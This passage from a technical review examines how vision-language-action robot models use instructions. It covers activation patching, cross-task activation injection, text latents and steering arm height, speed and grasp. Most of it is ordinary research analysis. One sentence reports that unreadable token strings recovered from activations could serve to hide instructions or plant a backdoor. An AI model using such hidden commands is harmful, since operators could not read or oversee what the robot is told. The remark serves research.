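In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) changed instructions in finer steps. They took 10,000 moments from recorded episodes of LIBERO's Long subset and altered only the text, in five ways. They replaced words with synonyms, replaced them with more general terms (such as "fruit" for "apple"), reversed directions such as "left" and "right", named an object absent from every scene, or deleted the instruction. Then, in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, they patched activations from runs with the original instructions into runs with the altered ones, in the action expert's residual stream.

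Both models were relatively insensitive to general terms and to mentions of absent objects. They reacted strongly to an empty instruction and most strongly to reversed directions. π0.5 was more sensitive than GR00T to changed verbs and less sensitive to changed nouns.

Naming an absent object had only a weak effect, whereas in the experiments with the apple and the banana a different noun redirected π0.5. The tasks explain much of the difference. In the fruit experiments, both fruits were on the table and either was a sensible target. An instruction to pick up something that isn't there gives the robot no alternative location, and most scenes in the Long subset belong to a single task, so the robot can carry on with the movement it learned for that scene. This is a problem for operators, because a robot that receives an impossible request should stop.

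These experiments measure the error between the predicted movement and the original demonstration. If "left plate" becomes "right plate" in the instruction, the error rises whether the robot reaches for the right plate or becomes confused. Wulff and Cangelosi therefore say that they measure whether and where language influences the action, not whether the model interprets the instruction correctly.

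In GR00T, the influence was mainly in the early layers that attend to the backbone, and its pattern matched their regular spacing. This is expected, because by default the action expert can attend to text only in every fourth layer. In π0.5, the influence was spread over the earliest layers and some later ones. The apple and banana experiments found a band at layers 14 to 16 instead, but they measured what the backbone supplies, while Wulff and Cangelosi patched the action expert's own vectors and used different data and a different score.

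Attribution patching, which estimates the results of exact patching with less compute, matched them closely for GR00T but not for π0.5. Relying on the estimate alone could therefore give misleading results for π0.5.

Wulff and Cangelosi also compared the geometry of the activations with and without the change, using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs. In GR00T, reversed directions had some of the largest effects on the action but changed this geometry comparatively little. "Left" and "right" may have very similar vectors, with a small difference between them determining where the arm goes. If so, the size of a change in the activations is a poor guide to its effect on the action.

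### A failed patch on OpenVLA

In *STAGE*, Jin, Liang and Shen (2026) report a case in which neither a new instruction nor a patch had much effect. They kept the image and the robot's state fixed and changed the instruction, for example from "pick up the black bowl" to "pick up the ramekin". Linear probes on OpenVLA identified the requested object without error at layer 8, layer 16 and the last layer. They also did so without the image, because the text contained the object's name. In a harder version, the instruction identified the object only by its position relative to another, such as to the left of the cookie box, and the probe's answer still changed correctly in all 180 test pairs.

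OpenVLA's actions hardly changed when the instruction requested a different object. To decide when two actions differ, Jin and colleagues rephrased instructions without altering their meaning and set the threshold so that 5 percent of the resulting changes in action exceeded it. When the requested object changed, 6.8 percent of OpenVLA's action changes exceeded the threshold, barely more than rewording alone would produce. For Octo, another open robot model, the figure was 42.7 percent, so the measure can detect a response when there is one. The result also held beyond the first step. In 300 pairs of 20-step rollouts with a version of OpenVLA trained on LIBERO, the arm approached the second object in 69.7 percent of runs that requested it and in 79.7 percent of runs that didn't.

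They then patched layer 16 in 100 examples, copying activations from the run with the new instruction into the run with the old one. Seven percent of actions exceeded the threshold, compared with 8 percent when the instruction itself changed. The patch moved the action towards the one the new instruction produces in only 37 percent of cases. On average, patching slightly increased the distance to that action, from 1.29 to 1.34 on their normalised scale.

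Jin and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They say it supports the view that the information is decodable and transfers weakly to the action, but doesn't prove that the model's action output ignores the information. Their caution is justified, because the patch at layer 16 can be expected to have at most the effect of the new instruction itself, and that instruction had almost no effect.

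Patches can also fail when the model does use the information. On OpenVLA-OFT, Grant, Zhao and Wang tried an edit that had restored many tasks in X-VLA. It adds back the average difference the instruction makes to the activations. The robot did the chosen task in all 30 attempts with the true instruction but in only 6 of 30 with filler alone, so it depended on the instruction. With the edit added to the filler, it succeeded in 8 of 30. The edit may have failed because an average over several rollouts lacks something that the real vectors have.

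An edit can also fail because it is made at the wrong layer. In π0.5, a pilot that edited the instruction's tokens at layers 9 and 13 of the backbone found no effect, but later edits at layers 2 and 5 worked. Other tokens had probably already taken in the instruction's content by layer 9. If the researchers had stopped after the pilot, they might have wrongly concluded that π0.5 doesn't use the instruction. Redundancy can hide an effect here too, as it does when researchers remove single SAE features.

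A patch may also be too small to show whether the controller uses a kind of information. At layer 17 of π0.5's action expert, Grant, Zhao and Wang found 20 of 1,024 numbers that help to tell tasks apart, and replaced only those with values from another task. The robot still completed its own task in every attempt for three of five task pairs. This does not establish that the decodable task information is unused, because replacing 15 numbers that encode the movement itself did just as little harm, and the action expert can hardly work without information about movement. Most likely the other thousand numbers carried enough of the same information.

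A failed patch therefore shows only that these activations, at this layer and these tokens, weren't enough to change the action in these runs. The failure is stronger evidence that the controller doesn't use the information if the same patch works in another scene or model, if the donor's instruction clearly changes the action when the robot receives it directly, and if patches at several layers and larger groups of tokens fail too. The most complete patch replaces everything the action expert receives from the backbone. With the robot's state and the noise unchanged, this has the same result as giving the robot the donor's input directly. If the action still stays the same, the action expert isn't using the difference at that moment, however well a probe can read it. For this reason, the direct comparison of instructions in *STAGE* is stronger evidence than the patch at layer 16 that OpenVLA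 makes little use of the object's name.

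## Whether a transferred activation carries a goal or a remembered movement

A patch that sends the arm to the other side of the table shows that the controller uses the transferred activations, but not whether they specify a goal or a remembered movement. Suppose a researcher records activations while a robot picks up a bowl. The researcher then places the bowl 15 centimetres to the right of its original position and writes the recorded activations back into the model. If they specify a goal, such as "get the bowl", the model can combine it with the new camera image, and the hand goes to the bowl. If they specify a remembered movement, the hand goes to the original position and misses the bowl.

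A remembered movement could be a fixed series of motor commands or a remembered destination that the model can approach from any starting position. Starting the hand somewhere else would distinguish these, because only a remembered destination would still bring the hand to the old place.

### Injecting one task's activations into another

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports the largest set of such transfers. Grant, Zhao and Wang run a source task and save activations every time the model computes a chunk. They then run a destination task, with its own scene and instruction, and overwrite its activations with the saved ones throughout the episode. In π0.5, they overwrite activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers (16 and 17, counting from 0) at all 50 action positions.

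To score an episode, they compare the direction of its actions with an ordinary source rollout and an ordinary destination rollout. With $c_{\text{src}}$ and $c_{\text{dst}}$ for the two cosine similarities, the episode counts as source behaviour if

$$c_{\text{src}} - c_{\text{dst}} > 0.05,$$

as destination behaviour if the difference is below −0.05, and otherwise as a tie. The override rate is the share of source episodes among those that aren't ties. A second version includes the ties and counts every case in which $c_{\text{src}}$ is the larger. All rates in the table are percentages.

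| Model | Injected episodes | Destination task completed | Override, ties excluded | Override, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0 | 96.4 | 77.9 |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 52.8 |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0 | 52.1 | 52.1 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0 | 57.0 | 6.7 |

Only π0.5 has a rate near 100 percent under every way of counting. GR00T's rate falls from 57.0 to 6.7 percent mostly because the last column compares the hand's velocity instead of the action vectors. Only 5.6 percent of its cases are ties, too few to explain most of the fall. X-VLA's last figure also uses velocity, and with action vectors it is 39.5 percent. In SmolVLA and GR00T, injection always stopped the destination task but didn't reliably produce the source task.

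Grant, Zhao and Wang conclude that fine-tuned VLAs learn "coordinate-bound motor programs", movements tied to absolute positions in the workspace. They suggest this is why such models fail when someone moves the objects.

### Why a late injection resembles a recording

For π0.5, the place of the injection nearly guarantees the result. After the last layer, only a small output step remains, and it has no access to the camera images. The action expert builds a chunk by starting from noise $\epsilon$ and adding ten small steps, so the source run's chunk is

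$$a_{\text{src}} = \epsilon_{\text{src}} + 0.1\sum_{k=1}^{10} v_k,$$

where $v_k$ is the direction computed at step $k$. Overwriting the last layer at every position makes the expert repeat the same ten directions, whatever is on the table. From a different noise sample, the result is

$$a = \epsilon_{\text{new}} + 0.1\sum_{k=1}^{10} v_k = a_{\text{src}} + (\epsilon_{\text{new}} - \epsilon_{\text{src}}).$$

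*Not All Features Are Created Equal* gives this formula and checks it in an appendix. When the injected run reused the source's noise, its action matched the source's exactly. With two fresh noise samples, the errors were 2.18 and 3.73, for an action of size 1.03. The simulated episodes in the table used fresh noise, so they contain this error. The override rate is still high, probably because the random errors change direction from chunk to chunk while the source's movement persists.

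With matched noise, then, the robot plays back recorded commands. This would happen even with a perfect policy that uses the camera to find the bowl at every moment. If a researcher recorded its last-layer activations with the bowl on the left, moved the bowl to the right and wrote the activations back, the hand would go left. The policy would be classified as coordinate-bound even though it tracks the bowl.

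### The displaced object on a physical arm

The objection matters most for the physical experiments, because they did use matched noise. Grant, Zhao and Wang fine-tuned π0.5 on 335 human-operated episodes of seven tabletop tasks on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. Without injected activations, the model succeeded in 160 of 210 trials. They then exchanged activations between the task of putting a soft toy in a bowl and the task of stacking a grey block on a blue one.

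| Condition | Block activations, toy instruction | Toy activations, block instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Injection of the source task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random direction of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

The table shows the number of rollouts in which the robot performed the source task. In the other eight rollouts with the toy's activations, the arm also reached for the toy at first but failed to grasp it.

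Next they moved the source object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during recording. In all 50 trials, 25 in each direction, the arm went to the recorded position, and the gripper closed even if nothing was there. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. A shift of about one centimetre was enough to make the grasp fail.

By the test at the start of this section, these activations carry a remembered movement. But the last two layers of any policy would give the same result, so the 50 trials don't show how π0.5 finds objects when nobody interferes. In the same experiment, the policy reached the object in its new place when it was given the source task's instruction and no injection. Grant, Zhao and Wang infer from this that the fixed coordinates belong to the injected activations. The comparison also counts against their wider claim, since this fine-tuned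 π0.5 could evidently adjust when an object was moved 10 to 15 centimetres, although they don't say how many trials the comparison included.

After the injected sequence ended, the policy resumed control and cycled through fragments of its trained tasks at their trained positions, which supports the remembered-movement interpretation. However, the scene at that point matched no stage of the policy's instruction, so this may not be how it normally behaves.

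### Random, weaker and earlier injections

The random-direction control tests whether any large disturbance could push the model into a familiar movement. In simulation, random vectors of the same size as the source activations gave an override rate of 50 percent in 50 episodes and 45.5 percent in another 200, as expected by chance. The content of the source activations therefore matters. But a random vector contains neither a goal nor a movement, so the control can't show which of the two the source activations contain.

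Weaker injections leave some of the live computation in place. Grant, Zhao and Wang mixed the two sets of activations in the same two layers,

$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{live}} + \alpha\,h_{\text{src}},$$

and ran 35 episodes of π0.5 at each strength.

| $\alpha$ | Source behaviour | Destination task completed | Mean $c_{\text{src}}$ | Mean $c_{\text{dst}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 34 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
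| 0.25 | 4 | 19 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 35 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 35 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

They read this as a graded bias on the movement rather than a program that switches on. But mixing activations this close to the output is roughly the same as mixing two movements, so replaying a remembered movement at half strength would also give a graded result. Similarity to the source is highest at half strength, perhaps because the half from the current run can still correct for the unmatched noise. At full strength the similarity is only 0.55, so "source behaviour" means that the actions resembled the source more than the destination. The robot may still have been far from performing the source task.

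Shuffling the saved steps shows another weakness of the score. A remembered movement needs its steps in order, since the hand must grasp an object before lifting it. Yet shuffling lowered the override rate only from 100 to 87 percent, and the rate with shuffled steps was between 70 and 83 percent in versions of π0.5 fine-tuned on different amounts of data. The score apparently depends a good deal on the overall direction of the source task's actions. A stricter measure compares whole hand paths, allowing for differences in speed. By that measure, 91 percent of injected episodes were closer to the source on LIBERO's Goal subset and 86 percent on Spatial, but only 46 percent of 24 episodes on Long. Grant, Zhao and Wang attribute the low figure to injected episodes that ended early.

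Cutting the fine-tuning data from 1,693 episodes to 168 left the override at 54 of 54. The paper takes this as a sign that the binding doesn't come from a shortage of demonstrations. Playback of a remembered movement would give the same result with any amount of data.

Injecting activations at earlier layers could in principle distinguish a goal from a remembered movement, because later layers could still take in the new scene. The paper's early-layer results come from OpenVLA-OFT, which was tested with injections at layers 0, 8, 16, 24 and the last one, separately and together. The pooled override rates were between 91 and 100 percent in the four LIBERO subsets, excluding ties. In that model, image, instruction and action positions share one stack, so if the injection overwrites the layer's output at all of them, as the paper's description suggests, later layers receive no information about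 the destination scene. A more informative experiment would overwrite an early layer of π0.5's action expert, whose later layers can still take in the current scene from the backbone, and then move the object.

### Where the goal and the movement seem to reside

The playback objection applies less to a comparison inside SmolVLA. Because of how the model's code runs its layers, the injection replaces only what each layer's feed-forward block adds to the residual stream, so the rest of the destination run's information still reaches later layers. Injection into the action expert produced source behaviour in 78.6 percent of episodes, compared with 25.6 percent for injection into the backbone. In failed episodes, the arm reached for wrong locations when expert activations were altered, and mostly stalled until time ran out when backbone activations were altered.

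*Not All Features Are Created Equal* concludes from this that the backbone selects the goal and the expert generates the movement. However, the expert's larger influence on direction would be expected in almost any VLA, because the expert is closer to the motors. Stalling is also ambiguous evidence, because a backbone whose layers conflict may produce vectors that the expert can't use. The pattern also doesn't hold for every training set. In SmolVLA's MetaWorld version, injection rarely redirected the arm, producing the source behaviour in only 12.4 percent of cases.

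Probes modestly support the division, though each half was measured on a different model. In SmolVLA, probes on the expert recovered 58 percent as much of the variation in the true physical state as an ideal reference probe, compared with 13 percent for probes on the backbone. In π0.5, probes on the backbone identified the task's goal with 56.4 percent accuracy at the first layer and 76.4 percent at layer 13, while accuracy for probes on the expert stayed between about 62 and 66 percent. The gap is not large, and the expert evidently contains a good deal of information about the goal too.

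The best evidence that the backbone selects the task comes from the edits that restored a task when filler had replaced the instruction. They worked on four of the five architectures, all except OpenVLA-OFT. In GR00T, adding the average difference between the true instruction and the filler at each instruction position gave 93 successes in 100 attempts, compared with 91 for the true instruction and 3 for the filler. In π0.5, a much smaller edit was enough. Grant, Zhao and Wang averaged the difference over all instruction positions to get one direction $d$ of length 1, and added it in proportion to the size of each vector:

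$$h'_p = h_p + \rho\,\lVert h_p\rVert\, d.$$

With this method applied at layer 2 of the backbone, the model completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 attempts, compared with 6 for a random direction. The same method failed in all 150 attempts with SmolVLA, but using a separate difference for each position worked in 26 of 50. Models therefore differ in how they store the selection.

The edit can't be playing back a recorded movement, because the direction is the same at every moment of the episode and so contains no sequence of motor commands. The model has to compute the movement from live images. But the edits came from rollouts in the same scenes, and nobody moved the objects. The edit could therefore succeed whether the vector meant "put the bowl on the plate" or "perform the movement learned under this instruction".

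### Text latents

Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, worked with the same part of the model and did move the objects. His subject was π0 after fine-tuning on LIBERO. For each task he ran the model on 20 recorded demonstrations and averaged the activations at the instruction's tokens over all $N$ frames:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\ell,p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} h_{\ell,p}(n).$$

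The result, which he calls a text latent, has one vector for each layer $\ell$ and each text position $p$. To test it, he replaced the instruction with spaces and added the text latent to the residual stream. He also found the vocabulary token most similar to each vector in an early layer and gave the model the resulting string as an ordinary prompt. The table gives success rates in percent over 100 runs.

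| Prompt | Object | Goal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 98 | 95 | 97 |
| Blank | 28 | 16 | 23 |
| Blank, with text latent added | 94 | 82 | 81 |
| Tokens recovered from layer 1 | 92 | 66 | 98 |
| Tokens recovered from layer 2 | 73 | 19 | 85 |
| Tokens recovered from layer 3 | 56 | – | 68 |

Most of a recovered prompt looks like gibberish, including fragments of code and characters from other scripts, with an occasional word such as "black", "cookie" or "stove". A person could hardly guess the task from such a prompt, yet π0 often performs it. The surviving words probably account for much of this success, since success on the Goal subset drops almost to the level of a blank prompt one layer later. Still, a string of tokens can work as a command without being a translation that an operator could read. Li points out that someone could use such prompts to hide instructions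 or plant a backdoor.

Li then blended the latents of two tasks. π0 can drop the cream cheese into the bowl and can lift the bowl onto the cabinet, but fails when asked to move the cream cheese onto the cabinet. His method, text latent interpolation, keeps the new instruction and changes the activations at step $i$ to

$$h' = h + \big[(1-\alpha)\mathcal{T}^1 + \alpha\mathcal{T}^2\big] - \big[(1-\alpha)\mathcal{T}^2 + \alpha\mathcal{T}^1\big], \qquad \alpha = i/\lambda,$$

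where $\lambda$ is about the length of a normal episode and $\alpha$ stops at 1. The formula simplifies to

$$h' = h + (1-2\alpha)\,(\mathcal{T}^1 - \mathcal{T}^2).$$

The edit starts at full strength towards the first task and away from the second, falls to zero halfway through, and ends at full strength in the opposite direction.

On 20 such recombined tasks, with ten runs each, the edit raised π0's success rate from 9 to 83 percent. The best of three other VLAs reached 21 percent without the edit. With a blank prompt in place of the new instruction, the edit gave only 25 percent, so the instruction contributed a lot. In the one task that failed every time, the robot was asked to move the bowl beside the plate to the stove, but it kept putting the bowl on the plate, as in the first of the two original tasks.

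### Object names that stand for places

Eight of the 20 tasks involve an object that was absent from the scene in training. Four of these take place in the scene of LIBERO's Goal subset. In one, orange juice stands where the wine bottle stood in the demonstrations, and the wine bottle stands where the cream cheese was. Li used the text latent and the word vectors for "put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet" to start the movement. The wine bottle was in view and within reach, but the arm went to where the bottle used to stand and picked up the orange juice. With the latent for placing something on the stove, the robot put objects into a basket that stood where the stove had been. Over the four tasks, 85 percent of runs succeeded, because the robot went to the old places.

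Here a transferred activation fails the test for a goal, and the playback objection doesn't apply, because the edit is in the backbone's text positions and the model computes the movement afresh. The movement is also more flexible than a recording, since no demonstration connects the first task's grasp with the second task's destination and the model must have generated the path between them. This fits a remembered destination better than a fixed series of commands.

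Ordinary instructions have the same effect in these models. In LIBERO's Object subset, the target is always in the centre or the top right corner. Li used "pick up the cream cheese" for every target in the centre and "pick up the alphabet soup" for every target in the corner. Four VLAs (π0, π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA) still picked up the right object in 86 to 99 percent of runs, even though it was usually neither cream cheese nor soup. When he put the target anywhere else, all four failed every time. The hand went to the target's usual place, took whatever was there and dropped it in the basket. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes the same mistake after objects were swapped. A model told to pick up the salad dressing grasped a tin of soup standing in its place.

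Grant, Zhao and Wang also report that changing the object's name made no significant difference to where π0.5's hand ended up. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every task in the Object subset ends at the basket and every task in the Spatial subset ends at the plate. The hand would finish in the same place even if the robot had fetched a different object.

### How much of the movement is remembered

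Further tests without any injection suggest that π0.5 reproduces some parts of a movement from memory and computes others from its visual input. *Ground, Guide, Act* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the LIBERO version of the model on 8,000 altered episodes. The model succeeded in 92.0 percent of episodes when only the wording changed and 80.2 percent when objects looked different, but in 22.2 percent when objects swapped places and 25.1 percent when the instruction named a new target.

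An ordinary position controller, which had the true location of the target, then moved the open gripper above it before handing over to the VLA. With objects in new places, π0.5 lifted the target in 93.1 percent of episodes, up from 42.3 percent. It grasped what was beneath the gripper, whereas a model that stored the whole movement as coordinates would have returned to the old place. π0.5 therefore seems to guide the grasp by sight once the hand is close. Only 42.3 percent of these episodes succeeded, but success rose to 68.5 percent when the controller also carried the object to its destination, so finding the right place was still a problem after the grasp.

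Models trained differently can follow objects to new positions. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports that π0 succeeded in 85 percent of attempts at a dish-cleaning task with objects in new positions, compared with 87 percent in familiar ones. In the same tests, OpenVLA-OFT's gripper moved to roughly the right place in 80 percent of attempts but then often missed the grasp by less than a centimetre. The fine-tuned π0.5 on the UR10e also followed a displaced object. In the apple and banana experiments, an early noun vector transferred from one layout to another sent the arm to that fruit's position in the new layout, as expected if the vector carries a goal.

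LIBERO's fixed layouts are a likely reason for the difference. If the cream cheese never moves during fine-tuning, a model can do as well by learning its position as by learning to recognize it. The layer at which the activation is transferred also matters. A noun vector inserted at an early layer passes through many later layers that can combine it with the image, whereas activations in the last layers of the action expert already encode a particular movement.

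### Whether joining two known tasks is understanding a new one

Li concludes that π0 has separate skills that can be combined, but can't combine them by itself. The rise from 9 to 83 percent supports the first claim. The model could already reach both places, but the ordinary instruction didn't get it to do so in the right order.

The person running the experiment supplied that order by choosing the two tasks, deciding which came first and setting the speed of the transition. They also shortened the transition for a task in which the wine bottle had to travel only a short way. Li also tried giving π0 the first task's instruction and replacing it with the second's halfway through, without changing any activations. This reached 69 percent. Most of the improvement therefore comes from breaking the task into two parts, and editing the activations adds another 14 percentage points.

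A robot that understood "put the orange juice on the stove" would identify the juice and the stove wherever they stood. In Li's experiment, the robot completed that task when the instruction named a different object, one that had previously been in the right location. Success on a recombined task is good evidence that the model can join movements in a new order, but not that it knows which objects the movements involve. A direct test would be to move the juice and the stove to places that appear in none of the demonstrations and repeat the blend with the same latents. The versions fine-tuned on LIBERO would probably fail this test too, since all four VLAs failed whenever the target was moved from its two usual places.

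## Steering speed, height and grasp by editing activations

Researchers replaced the instruction with filler, then restored the task by editing the model's activations. Those edits determined which task the robot did. An operator may also want to change how the robot does a task, such as having it carry a cup lower, move more slowly or pick up a mug by its handle. Several groups have tried to steer these properties one at a time.

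"Steering works" can mean three things. It can mean that the edited model, given the same images and instruction, outputs a different action in the intended direction. It can also mean that the arm moves differently over a whole rollout, or that it moves differently and still completes the task.

An output shift doesn't always lead to a motion shift. If an edit adds two millimetres of upward movement to every action, the camera will show the hand higher than in the demonstrations after a few actions. The model may then respond with a downward movement that cancels the edit. A motion shift can also ruin the task, for example if the arm rises 30 centimetres and stays there instead of moving the cup to the plate.

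### Clamping neurons labelled "low" and "slow"

Häon and colleagues steer with the value vectors of the feed-forward blocks, which they label by the tokens each vector promotes. They choose a set $S$ of vectors whose labels match a word such as "fast", and replace the coefficients of these vectors with a constant:

$$\tilde f_i(x) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } i \in S,\\ f_i(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

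Each coefficient is the activation of one neuron, so researchers call this clamping. It changes the block's output by

$$\sum_{i \in S} \big(\alpha - f_i(x)\big)\, w_i.$$

The effect of clamping a neuron's coefficient depends on what the coefficient would have been in that scene. If it would have been 0.5, clamping it at 10 makes the neuron's vector contribute twenty times as much. If it would have been 12, the same clamp reduces the vector's contribution. The method needs no robot data to find the neurons, because their labels come from the model's weights.

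In simulation, Häon and colleagues clamped sets of 10 or 20 neurons in OpenVLA at strengths from 2 to 20, with ten rollouts for each of LIBERO's ten Long tasks. The hand moved 27.73 percent further on average with the "fast" sets than with the "slow" ones, and 148.54 percent further in the most extreme setting. Because these figures compare the two kinds of steering, the whole difference could come from the slow sets.

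The effect size (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) ranged from −0.091 to 1.419. An effect of 1.4 is large, but the negative value means the difference went slightly the wrong way in at least one setting. The paper nevertheless reports $p < 0.001$ for all ten matched comparisons. If the effect size uses the spread of the paired differences, an effect of 0.091 needs about 1,300 pairs to reach that level, but each setting had only 100 rollouts. The test may have counted time steps as separate observations, which would exaggerate the significance because consecutive steps are closely related.

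They also clamped "up" neurons in the first half of OpenVLA's layers, the second half, or all of them. The average displacement was 0.007 for the first half, 0.086 for the second half and 0.098 for all layers. Nearly all of the effect came from the later layers, where labels are also more reliable. They call the displacement a Y-displacement, whereas Buurmeijer and colleagues use z for height in LIBERO. If both follow the simulator's axes, the "up" neurons were moving the hand sideways.

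For the physical tests, Häon and colleagues fine-tuned π0-FAST for a UR5 arm on 75 episodes in which an operator put a toy penguin in a basket. The operator carried it low in a third of the episodes, at medium height in another third and high in the rest. The instruction was always "place penguin in basket", so the model could learn all three heights without learning words for them. A second model learned to put a toy seal on a plate from 120 episodes recorded at slow, medium and fast speeds. For each kind of steering, the researchers chose six neurons by keyword, such as "slow" and "safe" for slow movement, and clamped their activations at 10.

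Over ten rollouts per condition, the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, while the "high" neurons left the maximum height about the same as without steering. Similarly, the "slow" neurons reduced the movement per step, while the "fast" neurons kept it close to the baseline. These results suggest that the model may already treat its ordinary movement as high and fast. If so, it mostly follows the high and fast demonstrations, although they made up only a third of its training data.

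In the speed test, the computer calculated an action for each steered version at every step, but the arm executed only the unsteered action. This allows a fair comparison of outputs, because every version receives the same images. It can't show whether steering would have slowed the arm over a rollout, since a shorter step would have changed the next image and perhaps the next action.

Adding the word to the instruction, as in "low place penguin in basket", had a weaker effect than clamping. Prompting was at a disadvantage because fine-tuning had used the same instruction for every height. Clamping six random neurons at the same strength changed little, so the labels seem to matter. But only one random set was tested, and another might have had a larger effect.

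### Clamping and task success

Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, point out that Häon's group doesn't report task success. They tested a similar clamp on a version of OpenVLA-OFT that outputs action tokens, with 50 starting positions for each of the ten tasks in LIBERO's Goal subset. They measure how high the robot carries an object as

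$$h_{\text{carry}} = \frac{\sum_t d_t\, z_t}{\sum_t d_t},$$

where $z_t$ is the hand's height, $d_t$ is the horizontal distance it covers in step $t$, and the sums include only steps in which the robot is carrying something. A robot that hovers in place covers no distance, so hovering can't raise its score.

The table converts their scores to millimetres. The bowl tasks are putting the bowl on the cabinet and on the plate, and the stove task is one of the other eight.

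| Edit | Height, bowl tasks | Success, bowl tasks | Height, stove task | Success, stove task | Success, other eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99% | 0 | 100% | 96% |
| Prompt with "high" added | +2 | 100% | +1 | 98% | 96% |
| 20 "up" neurons clamped at 10 | −7 | 88% | +3 | 98% | 63% |
| 20 "up" neurons clamped at 20 | – | 0% | −3 | 16% | 2% |

Clamping neurons labelled "up" at strength 10 lowered the bowl in two tasks and raised it slightly in a third, while success on the other eight tasks fell by a third. But when Tcheng and Zhu trained 256 extra parameters with reinforcement learning, the model carried the bowl 65 millimetres higher on average in the two tasks and succeeded in 93 percent of attempts. Success on the other eight tasks dropped to 54 percent, but scaling the weight change to 60 percent of its size restored it to 93 percent and kept 32 millimetres of the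 extra height. So clamping probably failed because of which neurons were chosen and how strongly they were clamped, not because of any limit on what the model can do.

### The smallest edit that changes a probe's prediction

Clamping selects directions by the words they promote. Buurmeijer and colleagues instead fit a linear probe to the quantity they want to control and move the activation along the probe's weights. Let $x$ be the average of a layer's token vectors and $\hat\xi = W \cdot x + b$ the probe's prediction. They look for the shortest push $u$ that brings the prediction into a chosen range:

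$$\min_u \lVert u \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \xi_{\min} \le W \cdot (x+u) + b \le \xi_{\max}.$$

If the prediction is already in the range, $u$ is zero. If it is too high, one can split $u$ into a part along $W$ and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles makes the push longer without changing the prediction, so the shortest push has the form $u = cW$. This changes the prediction by $c\lVert W\rVert^2$, which has to equal $\xi_{\max} - \hat\xi$. Therefore

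$$u = (\xi_{\max} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}.$$

If the prediction is too low, $\xi_{\min}$ takes the place of $\xi_{\max}$.

Take $W = (3, 4)$, a predicted value of 10 and an upper limit of 5. Then $\lVert W\rVert^2 = 25$, and

$$u = (5 - 10)\,\frac{(3,4)}{25} = (-0.6,\ -0.8).$$

The prediction changes by $3 \times (-0.6) + 4 \times (-0.8) = -5$, exactly enough to reach the limit. The push has length 1. Getting the same change by lowering only the second number would require a push of length 1.25.

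The controller adds $u$ to every token in the layer, which shifts their average by $u$. Buurmeijer and colleagues prove that this is the smallest total change to the tokens that produces that shift. The differences between tokens stay the same, as with the residual write-back for sparse autoencoders.

The controller recalculates the push for each activation. If the predictions in three scenes are 4, 7 and 12 and the limit is 5, it changes them by 0, −2 and −7. A fixed push of −4 would bring the average prediction below the limit, but it would leave the third at 8 and lower the first unnecessarily.

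The method guarantees what the probe will predict after the edit, but not what the robot will do. Let $g$ contain the rates at which the commanded height changes with each number in the activation, so that a small push $u$ changes the height by about $g \cdot u$. The push in the example makes the probe predict 5 regardless of $g$. If $g = (1, 0)$, the push lowers the hand by 0.6 units. If $g = (1, -1)$, it changes the height by $-0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2$ units, so the hand rises.

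Buurmeijer and colleagues pushed activations along the probe's weights, one layer at a time, in π0, which has an action expert, and π0-FAST, which outputs action tokens. Using 50 LIBERO episodes, they found that stronger pushes generally produced larger average changes in all six continuous action values, such as vertical movement. The gripper command responded less regularly.

### Limits on lifting, and choices of grasp and object

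Buurmeijer and colleagues then let π0.5 carry out its edited actions. In 100 rollouts per method on LIBERO's Spatial subset, they required the robot to lift the bowl either at most 10 centimetres or at least 20 during transport. With the controller, the robot met each requirement much more often than with the unedited model, and task success stayed high, though they plot these results without giving exact percentages. Asking for the change in the prompt had no meaningful effect. With clamped neurons, the robot met the upper limit in about 74 percent of rollouts and the lower limit in none. "Low" and "high" showed the same asymmetry on the UR5.

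Rejection sampling was another baseline. The model generates several action chunks, and the robot executes one that meets the requirement, if any does. Even with 100 candidates, fewer than 10 percent of rollouts satisfied either limit. The unedited model evidently seldom generates such movements, so the controller does more than select among the model's usual ones. Generating 100 candidates also increased median computing time by 583 percent, while the controller added about 1 percent.

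Clipping the commanded motion worked well too, although the lower limit needed a safety margin of four centimetres. An engineer who only wants to limit height can therefore do so without access to the activations. Editing activations is more useful for choices that a simple rule about the commands can't express, such as how to grasp an object. The table shows the percentage of rollouts in which π0.5 made the preferred choice. The wine bottle results come from 100 simulated rollouts, and the others from 50 rollouts each on a physical arm in the DROID setup.

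| Preferred choice | Unedited | Prompt | Clamped neurons | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle by the base, not the top | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
| Coffee mug by the handle, not the rim | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Banana for the blender, not a metal fork | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Glass bowl for the oven, not a plastic one | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

The mug result meets all three standards in a limited sense. The arm executed the edited actions, used the handle far more often, and picked up the mug with every method. For the blender and the oven, success meant handling the chosen object, and nobody evaluated whether the robot finished the whole task. Even with 50 correct choices out of 50, the true error rate could be as high as about 6 percent. Buurmeijer and colleagues say that the method doesn't guarantee safety and could work alongside filters on the robot's actions.

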